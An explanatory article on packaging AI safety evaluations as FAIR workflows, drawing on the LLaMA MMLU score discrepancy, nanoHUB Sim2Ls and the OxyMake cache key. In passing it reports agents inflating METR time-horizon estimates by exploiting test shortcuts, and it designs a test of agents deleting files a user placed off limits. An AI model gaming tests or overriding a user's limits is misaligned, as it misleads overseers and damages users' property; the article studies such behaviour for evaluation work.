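# Packaging AI safety evaluations as FAIR workflows: can it make results reproducible across labs?

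## Safety evaluations and what it means to reproduce one

An AI safety evaluation is a test that helps determine whether a model is safe to release or use. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Others measure how well a model's safeguards resist an attacker, or how likely the model is to misbehave on its own. Developers and outsiders both rely on the results, so it matters whether a second group could run the same test and get the same result. Scientists who run computer simulations partly address this problem by publishing their workflows as packages that other people can find, check and rerun, following the FAIR principles for research data (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable). Whether this would work for safety evaluations depends first on what an evaluation consists of and what counts as reproducing one.

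### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

A well-documented discrepancy from 2023 involves a much simpler kind of test. Meta's language model LLaMA 65B has two reported scores, 63.7 and 48.8 per cent, on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects with four options per question. The lower score appeared on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and users noticed that it was far below the number in Meta's paper.

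To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs that implemented MMLU with the same questions and correct answers, and described the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* LLaMA 65B scored 63.6 with the test creators' original code, 63.7 with Stanford's HELM, and 48.8 with the lm-evaluation-harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

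Some of the differences lay in the prompt, the text that the model receives. EleutherAI's version left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options; HELM added the word "Question" and a stray space. The scoring rules differed more. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer, even where the model would sooner have produced some unrelated word. HELM let the model produce text and gave credit only if that text was the correct letter. EleutherAI's code, as of January 2023, scored each complete answer *a*, letter and wording together, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens *t*:

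score(*a*) = Σ log p(*t*ᵢ | question, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest total counted as the model's choice. Under this rule, a model can give the letter C the highest probability and still lose the point because another option is shorter or has more predictable wording.

The sets of scores do not differ by a constant amount. GPT-NeoX-20B rose from 25.6 under HELM, little better than guessing, to 33.3 under EleutherAI's code. Falcon-40B fell from 57.1 to 52.7 but moved ahead of LLaMA 65B, which fell further. Anyone using the leaderboard to choose between those two models would have picked a different one depending on which software produced the scores.

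Meanwhile, a user in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* had traced the low scores to another cause, a fault in how EleutherAI's software split text into tokens, and reported that a later version scored LLaMA 65B at 63.7. Contributors also rewrote the software's MMLU test to match the original. Neither account shows how much of the 15-point gap came from the prompt, the scoring rule or the token fault. The gap is too large to be chance, since Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give margins of error of only 0.7 to 0.8 points for the models they ran on MMLU. They also found that switching from one common prompt style to another raised Mistral-7B from 50.1 to 72.4 on ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice test, and lowered Falcon-7B from 40.2 to 25.9.

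### From task to score

MMLU tests knowledge with questions that each take one exchange with the model. Many current safety evaluations are agentic, meaning the model works through a task over many steps, using tools. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model, working alone, can break into a small simulated company network and retrieve a file.

The evaluator starts with a dataset, which is a collection of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Here, each task might be a network with a different weakness. The prompt describes what the model should do. The model then acts through an agent scaffold, which consists of the instructions, tools and memory around the model and the control loop that passes its commands to a tool and returns the output. The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated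 environment such as a virtual machine, so that an attack on the practice network cannot reach a real one.

Every step involves a model call, which is a request to a particular model under particular settings, such as how much randomness to allow, how much reasoning to permit and whether the developer's safeguards are on. The token budget also matters a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. A score from such a test measures the model's performance at that budget and gives little indication of the best it can do.

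While the agent works, the software logs the prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. The evaluation must then determine whether the agent succeeded. In the network example, a short program can check whether the file arrived, which is more reliable than the agent's own account. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports making a reservation, where the real test is whether the reservation exists in the database. When a program can't assess success, as with the quality of a written attack plan, evaluators often use a judge, which is a second language model that scores the output against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The judge's own prompt and settings can also affect the score.

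Scoring decisions can affect an evaluation's result as much as the model's behavior does. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent can finish with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes, the estimate from the same attempts fell to about 6 hours.

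The last step is aggregation, which turns many task results into one number. Evaluators often run several epochs, meaning complete passes over the dataset, because an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. If an agent succeeds on 75 per cent of independent attempts at a task, its average is 75 per cent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent, and its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. All three are legitimate summaries. The 42 per cent figure may matter most for a customer-service agent, while the 98 per cent figure better reflects the danger of a hacking tool that an attacker can run repeatedly.

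Researchers and companies use the word "harness" to mean different things. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a project to collect evaluation results in a common format, use it for evaluation software such as HELM. OpenAI uses it for the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs the tests from end to end, from an "agent harness", which turns the model into an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that even practitioners find the vocabulary confusing. From here on, *evaluation harness* means the whole pipeline that presents tasks, runs the model, records what it does and scores the result. *Agent scaffold* means the part that lets the model act. *Evaluation framework* means general software for building and running harnesses, such as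 Inspect or HELM. By these definitions, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is a framework despite its name, and the MMLU setup that returned 48.8 was one harness built with it.

### Who runs evaluations and who checks them

Developers evaluate their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also evaluate them. Ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also run evaluations.

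The main reason for one group to check another's results is that developers have a stake in the outcome. Biderman and colleagues describe published evaluations as advertisements as well as scorecards, and complain of a norm under which developers "grade their own homework". The other reason is to catch honest mistakes. *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a hosting company may serve a degraded version of a model without any obvious sign. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies.

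Outside evaluation expanded in the autumn of 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, and argues that the terms fall short of what its chief executive had pledged. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on companies to admit several evaluators and let them share how their conclusions differ. If companies agree, disagreements between evaluators will be reported more often,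 and someone will have to determine whether each one concerns the model or the test.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A team *repeats* an evaluation when it runs its own setup again. A different team *reproduces* the evaluation when it uses the first team's materials, and *replicates* it when it builds new materials to test the same thing. The last two definitions follow *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) from ACM, the main professional society for computing. ACM previously used "reproduce" and "replicate" the other way round, so older computer science papers may do the same.

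In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) sees little value in a second team simply running the first team's code, at least on the same hardware, because the only thing that changes is who runs it. The LLaMA case partly supports his view. A second team running the same version of EleutherAI's code on the same model would presumably have got 48.8 again and taken it as confirmation. The problem showed up because other people had implemented MMLU independently, which is closer to replication.

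But replication alone would have produced two different numbers without explaining why they differed. Hugging Face could trace the gap because all three programs were public and it could identify the exact version of each. Shared materials also let an outsider change one part at a time, an advantage that Gundersen himself points out. In safety work, even rerunning the published materials unchanged has some value, since it can show whether they produce the published number.

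### Three standards of agreement

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, commit to reproducible evaluations. The chapter defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent" results from the same data, code and conditions. A company can demonstrate this by having an independent party reproduce the results, by giving enough of the materials to the EU's AI Office, or by using public tools and interfaces, so it might meet the requirement without anyone having rerun the test. The definition doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as consistent.

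There are at least three possible answers:

- **Exact agreement:** the two runs give identical outputs.
- **Statistical agreement:** the outputs may vary, but the scores differ by no more than chance allows.
- **Conclusion-level agreement:** both runs support the same safety finding, whatever the scores.

Gundersen similarly distinguishes between reproducing an experiment's outcome, its analysis and its interpretation. But his middle category requires the same analysis to lead to the same conclusion, and sets no limit on how much the scores may differ. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of two image classifiers. A second team's classifiers may label individual pictures differently, but the analysis is still reproduced if the same classifier performs significantly better.

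The LLaMA scores of 63.7 and 63.6 fail the exact standard, but they are well within the margins that Biderman and colleagues found for MMLU, and both put the model ahead of Falcon-40B. The score of 48.8 meets none of these three standards.

A safety threshold can separate the standards more awkwardly. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 200 hacking tasks. One lab's run solves 104 tasks (52 per cent) and another's solves 94 (47 per cent). Treating each task as an independent draw, two runs of *n* tasks with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree statistically, at the usual 95 per cent level, if

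|*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≤ 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The right-hand side comes to about 9.8 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points is unremarkable, yet one lab would require the safeguards and the other would not. If the labs had counted 180 and 130 successes instead, both would have required the safeguards, even though a gap of 25 points almost certainly means that something differed between the runs. A decision-maker needs the labs to agree on the conclusion, but that agreement is a poor test of whether two harnesses measure the same thing.

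### What reproduction from a package would require

Suppose, then, that a developer publishes a safety finding along with a package meant to let another lab reproduce it. For that to work, three premises have to hold:

1. The evaluation can be fully declared. Someone can write down every choice that affects the result.
2. The declared parts can be shared. The other lab can obtain each part, or at least run it, and that includes the model.
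3. The same declared inputs give the same result within a known error.

Declaring an evaluation in full is hard. In 2023, "LLaMA 65B on MMLU with five worked examples" looked like a complete description, but evaluations that fitted it produced scores of both 63.7 and 48.8. Sharing is also hard, because companies keep their best models on their own machines and published tasks can end up in the training data of later models. The other lab needs to know how large a difference to expect before it can call a result a failure, because identical requests to a model can give different outputs even with the randomness setting at zero.

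The premises are also hard to test separately, because a missing declaration can look like random error. If a lab had rerun the leaderboard's MMLU test after the fixes without recording the software version, it would have seen LLaMA 65B gain about 15 points and had no recorded change to explain the gain.

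## How FAIR simulation workflows are packaged

The FAIR principles were a response to a more basic problem than reproduction. Scientists often couldn't find each other's data, or couldn't make sense of it when they did. In *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) give the example of a biologist who wants to compare their gene expression results for a little-known pathogen with other people's. No specialist archive covers the subject, so the biologist has to guess where such data might be, then work out the file format and whether the licence permits reuse. Gathering the data can take weeks or months of expert work, which Wilkinson and colleagues blame on the way people publish data, not on a lack of technology.

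### The four principles

A 2014 workshop in Leiden produced the first draft of the principles. The final version has 15 principles under four headings. Data are *findable* if they have a permanent identifier, a detailed description and an entry in a searchable index. They are *accessible* if anyone with the identifier can retrieve them through a standard, open protocol, such as the one web browsers use. *Interoperable* data use shared formats and vocabularies, so that a program can combine them with data from elsewhere. *Reusable* data come with a licence and a record of their origin. The descriptions, or metadata, matter as much as the data because the principles were meant to let software find and use a dataset without human help.

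As reproduced in ELIXIR-UK's *FAIR and its origins*, principle A1.2 allows for "an authentication and authorization procedure, where necessary", and A2 requires metadata to remain accessible even when the data are gone. GO FAIR's guide to the first principle, *A1.2*, explains that accessible data need not be open or free, and that even heavily protected data can be FAIR if the owner states the exact conditions of access. Its examples of suitable protocols include the telephone. For very sensitive data, Wilkinson and colleagues consider it a high degree of FAIRness to publish a rich description and clear rules for access, without the data. Outsiders can therefore learn about a FAIR dataset and apply for access, but the owner may refuse.

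The principles are also not a technical standard. They don't prescribe particular software, and a publisher can adopt them one at a time, so two datasets labeled FAIR may have little in common.

### From data to workflows

A computational workflow is a series of programs in which the output of one step becomes the input of the next. The 2016 FAIR principles covered workflows in general terms. *FAIR computational workflows* (Goble, Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues, 2020) argues that workflows need their own interpretation of FAIR because they consist of executable steps and keep changing as people develop them.

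A working group of the Workflows Community Initiative, with experts from 40 organisations in 13 countries, then took up the question. The group debated for many months whether to write new principles and decided to adapt the existing ones for data and software, as Wilkinson (a different Wilkinson), Aloqalaa and colleagues (2024) report in *Applying the FAIR Principles to computational workflows*. Under the adapted principles, each version of a workflow gets its own identifier, and so do its components, because researchers constantly copy and modify parts of each other's workflows and often don't name the result. A workflow should also come with its provenance, a detailed record of how it and its outputs were produced.

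The group had to work out how the rule that metadata should outlive the data applies to workflows. A workflow is software, and software stops working when the programs and online services it depends on change or disappear, which the group calls "software rot". Packaging all the code together helps, but it can't preserve a tool that runs on someone else's server. But a workflow also describes a method, and the group decided to treat that description as metadata. It should stay readable after the workflow stops running, so that people can still examine the method or rebuild it in another system. *An Ecosystem of Services for FAIR Computational Workflows* (Wilkinson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a service called LifeMonitor that tests workflows over time, which should at least show when one has stopped working.

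The working group acknowledges that the FAIR principles don't cover the quality of a workflow or how reproducible its results are. They don't require openness either, so a company can apply them entirely in-house. A workflow can also be FAIR if it runs at only one computing centre. One of the group's own examples, a workflow for simulating proteins, doesn't fully meet two of the four main interoperability principles.

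Workflows are still hard to find. *WorkflowHub* (2024) describes them as scattered across many systems and introduces a registry that listed more than 700 at the time. The registry stores workflows with example data but leaves the results of actual runs to other repositories. The nanoHUB platform keeps the workflow, the machines that run it and the results in one place, so it is a more complete test of FAIR workflow packaging.

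### Inside a Sim2L

nanoHUB is a free website for running scientific simulations, mostly in nanotechnology and materials science. Purdue University created it, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center operates it. By early 2023 more than 165,000 people had run simulations there. A Sim2L (pronounced "sim tool") is nanoHUB's version of a workflow package, meaning a published, versioned unit that holds the code, environment, declared inputs and outputs, and description of a computation. Hunt, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Sim2Ls*, designed it because most research workflows relied on improvised scripts and manual steps that no one had properly written down.

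Each Sim2L is a Jupyter notebook, a document made up of cells that contain text or runnable code. One cell describes the tool in plain language. Another lists the inputs in YAML, a simple text format for names and values. The list is fixed and has to include every value a user may change. The developer sets everything else in the code.

An input has one of ten types: Boolean (true or false), Integer, Number, Array, Text, Choice, List, Dictionary, Image or Element. The last of these takes the symbol of a chemical element and looks up a property such as its atomic mass. Integers and numbers can have a minimum and a maximum, and numbers and arrays can have units. The release history of nanoHUB's *SimTool* (2019), the software library behind Sim2Ls, shows that a version from December 2022 added File and Tag types. In simplified form, the declaration of a crystal's atomic spacing might look like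 this:

```
lattice_parameter:
    type: Number
    description: Lattice parameter of the crystal
    units: angstrom
    min: 2
    max: 10
    value: 4
```

When a user requests a run, the library converts the units, checks every input against its declaration, and refuses the run if any input fails. If all inputs pass, a program called Papermill replaces the defaults in the notebook's parameter cell with the user's values and executes the notebook. The cells that follow contain the whole computation, including preparing input files and analyzing raw results. Hunt and colleagues insist on including these steps because publications tend to describe them poorly even though they can change the answer.

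The outputs have their own fixed list, with the same types. If the notebook finishes without saving one of them, the library returns an error. Together, the two lists form a verified interface, meaning that software checks the declared inputs before a run and the declared outputs after it. A user can rely on getting every declared output, but the checks don't guarantee that the values are correct. A developer can also bypass most of the checks by declaring a single input file and a single archive of results. Hunt and colleagues strongly discourage this because nobody could then search the results by temperature or material.

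The notebook also needs the right software to run. nanoHUB can copy its own environment into a container, a package of the programs and libraries a computation needs, and send it to other machines, such as a supercomputer. Harwani, Verduzco and colleagues (2024) write in *Accelerating active learning materials discovery with FAIR data and workflows* that this guarantees reproducibility across systems. That seems too strong, because a workflow can download files from outside its container while it runs. The melting-point tool described below, for example, downloads one of its main inputs from another website.

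Each published version of a tool gets its own DOI (digital object identifier), the same kind of permanent identifier that journals give to articles. Mejia, Clark and colleagues explain in *nanoHUB services for FAIR simulations and data* (2023) that this preserves the history of the code. A scientist can cite the exact version behind a result, and a reader can see whether a newer one exists, but the DOI does not keep the old version running.

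### The cache and the results database

nanoHUB stores every successful run in a cache. When a new request arrives, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes, and looks for a match among the earlier requests. If there is one, the user gets the stored result almost at once. The set of values that decides whether a stored result may answer a new request is the *cache key*. Caching is especially useful in teaching, where a whole class may run the same simulation. After nanoHUB put its cache into full service in 2019, the number of jobs that it had to compute fell for a time, while the number of answers from the cache rose sharply.

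The outputs also go into ResultsDB, a database that anyone with a free account can search. Each record holds all the inputs and outputs of one run, the date and an identifier. In January 2023, ResultsDB contained more than 1.26 million entries from tools built with Rappture, nanoHUB's older software for making simulation tools, and more than 12,700 from Sim2Ls, which were then fairly new. These figures count runs, so they are a poor measure of how many people use the packages. One published search for heat-resistant alloys took 3,039 simulations, which would be almost a quarter of the Sim2L entries if the database kept them all.

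A cached result is the stored output of an earlier run, so it matches that run exactly. To check whether the workflow would produce the same result again, a scientist has to bypass the cache. The Sim2L library has a setting for this.

### The melting-point tool

One of Hunt and colleagues' two examples is a Sim2L that calculates the melting temperature of a metal. A solid and its liquid can exist side by side in equilibrium only at that temperature. The workflow simulates a block of metal and heats one half enough to melt it while keeping the other half solid. After 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), it stops controlling the temperature. As some of the metal melts and some freezes, the block's temperature drifts towards the melting point. If the whole block freezes because the starting temperatures were too low, or melts because they were too high, the user has to adjust them and try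 again.

The user chooses one of 29 metals, one of three crystal structures, the two starting temperatures and the length of the run. The user also enters the lattice parameter, the width of the crystal's repeating unit, which must be between 2 and 10 ångströms (Å). The library converts units before checking this range, so it accepts 0.5 nm (5 Å) but rejects 5 nm (50 Å) and does not start the simulation. Without the check, such a mistake could waste hours of computing or, worse, produce a wrong number that looks reasonable.

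The range only catches gross errors, though. Copper's lattice parameter is about 3.6 Å, but the tool would accept 5 Å for it, as it would for any other metal on the list.

The last major input is an interatomic model, the set of equations that describes how the atoms attract and repel each other. The workflow downloads the chosen model from OpenKIM, an online repository, and passes it to the simulation program LAMMPS.

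Besides a temperature, the tool reports a 95 per cent confidence interval and two true-or-false outputs that help the user decide whether to trust the temperature. "Coexistence" is true if 35 to 65 per cent of the atoms are still in the original crystal structure and 35 to 65 per cent are liquid. "Steady state" is true if the temperature has stopped changing much, which the workflow tests by fitting a line to 20 picoseconds of temperature readings and requiring a slope of no more than 10 kelvin per picosecond in either direction. As published, the second threshold is surprisingly loose, because a temperature drifting at the maximum permitted rate would change by 200 kelvin during the test and still pass.

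Hunt and colleagues ran the tool on copper and nickel with every suitable model in OpenKIM. Some runs passed both tests, some reached coexistence but needed more time to settle, and some never reached coexistence. All of these can count as complete runs under the verified interface, because even a run in which the metal melts entirely produces a temperature, a confidence interval and two flags. The interface ensures that the flags are reported, but users have to read them to find out whether a run passed both tests.

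Neither flag tests whether the interatomic model suits the metal, and nor does the confidence interval, because it comes from temperature fluctuations within a single run. Harwani and colleagues acknowledge that the model used in a related Sim2L for alloys tends to overestimate melting temperatures, and they warn against using their results to choose alloys for real experiments. Another lab could rerun that package without error and get the same wrong temperature.

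### Reusing stored runs

Harwani and colleagues tested how useful the stored results were. An earlier study had used the alloy Sim2L to search 555 mixtures of chromium, cobalt, copper, iron and nickel for the one with the highest melting temperature. The search typically tested about 15 alloys and needed four simulations for each, because the first guess at the starting temperatures was often wrong. Harwani and colleagues used the records of those runs in ResultsDB to train a model that predicted each alloy's melting temperature and, from that, suitable starting temperatures. They then searched the same 555 alloys for the one with the *lowest* melting temperature.

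Most versions of the new search found the answer after trying three alloys, using about six simulations. For comparison, the team also gave the new task to the original workflow with its original 40 data points. One version needed 16 alloys and 65 simulations, and another hadn't found the answer after 40 alloys. The tenfold gain isn't all due to the stored data, because the team also changed how it corrected failed runs, adjusting the temperatures by 2.5 per cent at a time instead of 5. But the study shows that stored results can be useful for a question nobody had in mind when they were stored, provided that the inputs and outputs are clearly defined.

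It also gives a rare look at how well the results repeat. Different versions of the search picked many of the same alloys and simulated them independently, and the temperatures differed by about 10 K. The workflow places the different kinds of atom at random, which probably explains part of the spread. The three lowest-melting alloys were:

| Alloy | Mean melting temperature | Standard deviation between runs |
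|---|---|---|
| 50% chromium, 50% copper | 1535 K | 12 K |
| 40% chromium, 50% copper, 10% cobalt | 1564 K | 9 K |
| 40% chromium, 50% copper, 10% nickel | 1566 K | 11 K |

A lab that reran the package once for each alloy would probably also find that the chromium–copper alloy has the lowest melting temperature, since it is about 30 K below the others, but it could easily get the other two in the opposite order. Even with the same code on the same platform, results should not be expected to match exactly, and a user needs to know the spread between runs before deciding whether two results conflict. If the repeated runs had been identical requests with the cache switched on, nanoHUB would have returned the first temperature every time and hidden the spread.

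The study is a weak test of reproducibility between labs because its corresponding author, Alejandro Strachan, helped create Sim2Ls. He was also corresponding author on *A collaborative digital twin built on FAIR data and compute infrastructure* (2025), which extended the format beyond simulation by using a Sim2L to process images. A better test would have an unconnected lab run the published package on its own machines and compare its result with the published one.

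### What nanoHUB depends on

Sim2Ls work well partly because nanoHUB runs them. In Bruch (2024), *Cutting-Edge Platform Enables Complex Simulations, Data Analysis with a Few Clicks*, Strachan describes them as making workflows and results FAIR "without requiring effort on the part of the user". This is possible because the platform handles every request, controls the software environment and can save each result. If labs ran the same notebooks separately, someone would have to collect the results and check that the environments matched. Containers make this easier, but Wilkinson, Aloqalaa and colleagues doubt that they will ever fully solve the problem on the largest supercomputers, where a workflow may depend on a carefully tuned machine.

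The computing also needs funding. The US National Science Foundation renewed its support for nanoHUB with $14.5 million over five years, according to Purdue University's *$14.5M for nanoHUB will keep technology pipeline flowing* (2019). Purdue University (2025) later announced another $7 million over five years for Chipshub, a free chip design platform that runs on nanoHUB. Because the money is public, a student can repeat a simulation without a budget, and nobody has a financial reason to keep the results private.

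The central programs and data are mostly open too. LAMMPS is open-source, anyone can download models from OpenKIM, and ResultsDB's licence permits reuse with attribution. nanoHUB also hosts some commercial software, so a tool can run there without open code. Open code matters more to an outsider who wants to inspect the calculation or move it elsewhere.

Finally, each Sim2L does one narrow job. LAMMPS can simulate anything from metals under shock to biological materials, and a package that exposed all its options would need a very long list of inputs with few sensible limits. The melting-point tool calculates only one property, for 29 metals, so its developers could decide in advance which input values make sense and what would count as a bad run. Hunt and colleagues recommend this approach in general, and credit the success of the big materials databases partly to how specific their contents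 are.

### A stricter cache key

nanoHUB can treat two identical requests as the same computation because it controls the code and the environment behind them. Without a common host, the key itself has to carry that information. OxyMake, a program for running workflows that Sérié (2026), in *OxyMake*, describes, takes this approach. It is a content-addressed system, which means that it identifies a computation by hashing the contents of what went into it, and ignores where and when the computation took place. Some other workflow programs rely on the dates of files or on records stored with one copy of a project, which are of no use to a colleague with a fresh copy.

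OxyMake computes the cache key *k* for each step as

*k* = BLAKE3(*v* ‖ *h*_rule ‖ *h*_inputs ‖ *h*_params ‖ *h*_env ‖ *h*_shell ‖ *p*)

BLAKE3 is a hash function, and the symbol ‖ means the pieces are joined end to end. The first piece, *v*, is the version of the key format. The next four cover the step's code, the names and contents of its declared input files, its parameters, and the description of its software environment. The sixth identifies the program that runs the commands, and the seventh identifies the operating system and processor type. If any of these changes, the key changes and OxyMake won't reuse the old result.

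Sérié illustrates this with a seven-job workflow that generates data for three samples, calculates statistics for each and merges them into a report. If someone edits the statistics code, the keys of the three data-generating jobs stay the same, so OxyMake skips those jobs. The same rule would have distinguished the 2023 MMLU scores. The three programs that Hugging Face compared would have had different keys because their code differed, even though people described all three tests in the same words.

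The key covers only declared inputs. If a step calls a helper script that the workflow's author forgot to list, and someone later changes the script, the key stays the same and OxyMake returns the old result. Sérié considers this more dangerous than an unnecessary rerun because it happens silently. Nix, a system for building software, avoids the problem by running each build in an isolated space that contains only the declared inputs, so a forgotten file causes an immediate failure. OxyMake doesn't isolate its steps because it has to run ordinary code on machines where isolation may not be available. It also records a container's name as the author wrote it, and some names can later point to different contents.

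OxyMake is at an early stage. Sérié tested it on one machine, where a first run took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as with Snakemake, a widely used alternative. Two labs with the same files and the same type of machine will compute the same key, but the index that connects keys to stored results stays on each lab's computer, so the labs would have to copy it to share results. Sérié also claims that the same workflow gives the same outputs only when its steps are deterministic, meaning that they always turn the same inputs into the same output. The claim would cover the alloy simulation, which places its atoms at random, only if its author fixed the random numbers and declared them too.

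## Declaring and checking an evaluation's inputs and outputs

Sim2Ls and OxyMake both depend on someone listing a computation's inputs. The melting-point tool has seven main inputs. A safety evaluation of an agent has more, and some of them, such as the agent scaffold, are programs that developers change often.

### An example with 100 scenarios

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent deletes files after the user has told it to leave them alone. The test has 100 scenarios, each of which gives the agent a small file system in a sandbox and a task that requires deleting files, such as freeing two gigabytes of disk space. The instructions put one folder off limits. Deleting that folder would be the quickest way to finish, but the agent can always complete the task without touching it.

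A program hashes every protected file before the agent starts and again afterwards. If any file has disappeared or changed, the attempt counts as a violation. A judge then reads the transcript for things the program can't detect, such as whether the agent declined the job.

A package for this test could declare its inputs as follows:

| Input | What the interface accepts | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
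| Model | Exact snapshot, no aliases | examplelab-5-2026-11-03 |
| Reasoning effort | Low, medium or high | High |
| Temperature (randomness) | 0 to 1, or "not adjustable" | Not adjustable |
| Token budget per attempt | 100,000 to 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Tools | Shell, file editor, web search | Shell, file editor |
| Agent scaffold | Commit | 9f3c21e |
| Sandbox image | Digest | 71b04d… |
| Dataset | Hash | c08e5a… |
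| Judge | Exact snapshot | examplejudge-2-2026-08-19 |
| Rubric | Version number | 1.2.0 |
| Epochs | 1 to 20 | 5 |
| Developer's safeguards | On or off | On |

A commit identifies one saved state of code in Git, a program for tracking changes to code. A digest is a hash of a container's contents. Software can check identifiers like these. Before a run, it can hash the 100 scenarios on the second lab's disk and stop if a single word differs from the published set. A label such as "latest version" wouldn't allow this check, because it would match whatever version the lab had.

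The model is harder to check, because the evaluator usually sends a model name to a company's server and has to trust that the named model produced the response. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit in which language models read start-up pitches with different founder profiles and decided how much to invest. The audit's later rounds logged both the requested model name and the name the server returned, and the two always matched. The first round did not store the returned name. Logging both names can reveal a substitution that the evaluator might otherwise miss, but a match does not prove that the requested model ran, because the company supplies the returned name.

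The same audit set the temperature to 0.7 where the provider accepted a value and left every other setting at the provider's default, so the table allows "not adjustable" as an entry. If the interface required a number, evaluators would have to enter one that had no effect, and two labs might enter different numbers for identical runs.

The list probably still isn't complete. In its guidance for evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks for the provider that serves the model, since two providers can offer the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in) or at different numerical precision. The wording of the instructions also matters for the deletion test, but the dataset hash covers it if the dataset includes the instructions.

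A hash doesn't show how the evaluator arrived at the dataset or the prompts. According to the network's guidance, one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation is adjusting prompts on the same tasks used for the published score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final run. An evaluator with only 100 scenarios would then have 20 to 30 left to report on, so it would be better to write a separate set for adjustments and give it its own hash.

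### Declaring the outputs

With five epochs, the test makes 500 attempts. The outputs of one run might be:

| Output | What the interface requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0 to 1, share of all attempts, lower is better | 0.04 |
| 95 per cent interval | Two numbers from 0 to 1, for scenarios of this kind | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Refusals | Whole number, 0 to 500 | 90 |
| Errors | Whole number, 0 to 500 | 10 |
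| Flagged shortcuts | Whole number, 0 to 500 | 18 |

The phrase "share of all attempts" matters because a lab could honestly publish any of three figures as "the violation rate". Of 500 attempts, the agent refused 90, technical errors ended 10, and the agent finished 400. It deleted protected files in 20 of the finished attempts, which is 4 per cent of all attempts or 5 per cent of finished ones. If those violations occurred in 12 of the 100 scenarios, the agent failed at least once in 12 per cent of scenarios. With the counts and the individual results, a reader can convert one figure into another.

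An evaluation should count errors separately because they don't always occur at random. An agent that deletes the wrong file may crash its own sandbox, and a harness that drops crashed attempts would then discard some of the worst violations. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that one model's failed responses clustered in certain hours and among certain kinds of founder, so leaving them out would have biased that model's result.

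The interval needs a definition as well. In AI 800-3, a publication on benchmark statistics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The news site Executive Gov notes that the two require different calculations. Suppose that all 20 violations had come from four scenarios in which the agent deleted the files every time. A rerun of the same 100 scenarios would probably give 4 per cent again, with almost no spread. But anyone asking about such scenarios in general effectively has 100 observations, not 500, and the margin of error is

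1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 0.038

or nearly 4 percentage points either way. Treating all 500 attempts as independent would give 1.7 points, which is too wide for the first question and too narrow for the second. NIST tested a type of regression on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it measured the wider uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. Whichever method a lab chooses, the interface has to specify which question the interval answers.

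### What existing tools record

Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), already covers much of this. *Log Files*, part of AISI's documentation, explains that Inspect writes a log for every evaluation. For the deletion test, the log would hold the model and its settings, the components that drove the agent, the number of tokens it used, the overall results, and the input, output and score of each attempt. The log also records a status, such as "success" or "error", which users should check before analyzing the results. One command exports a run's configuration from the log to a short file, and another starts a new run from that file.

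For a lab that already has the right code, this comes close to a workflow package. But Inspect leaves many of the checks to the user. It counts refusals but logs a warning or fails the attempt only if the user has turned on the relevant option. By default, it keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. The author of the deletion test could turn all of this on, but another author might not.

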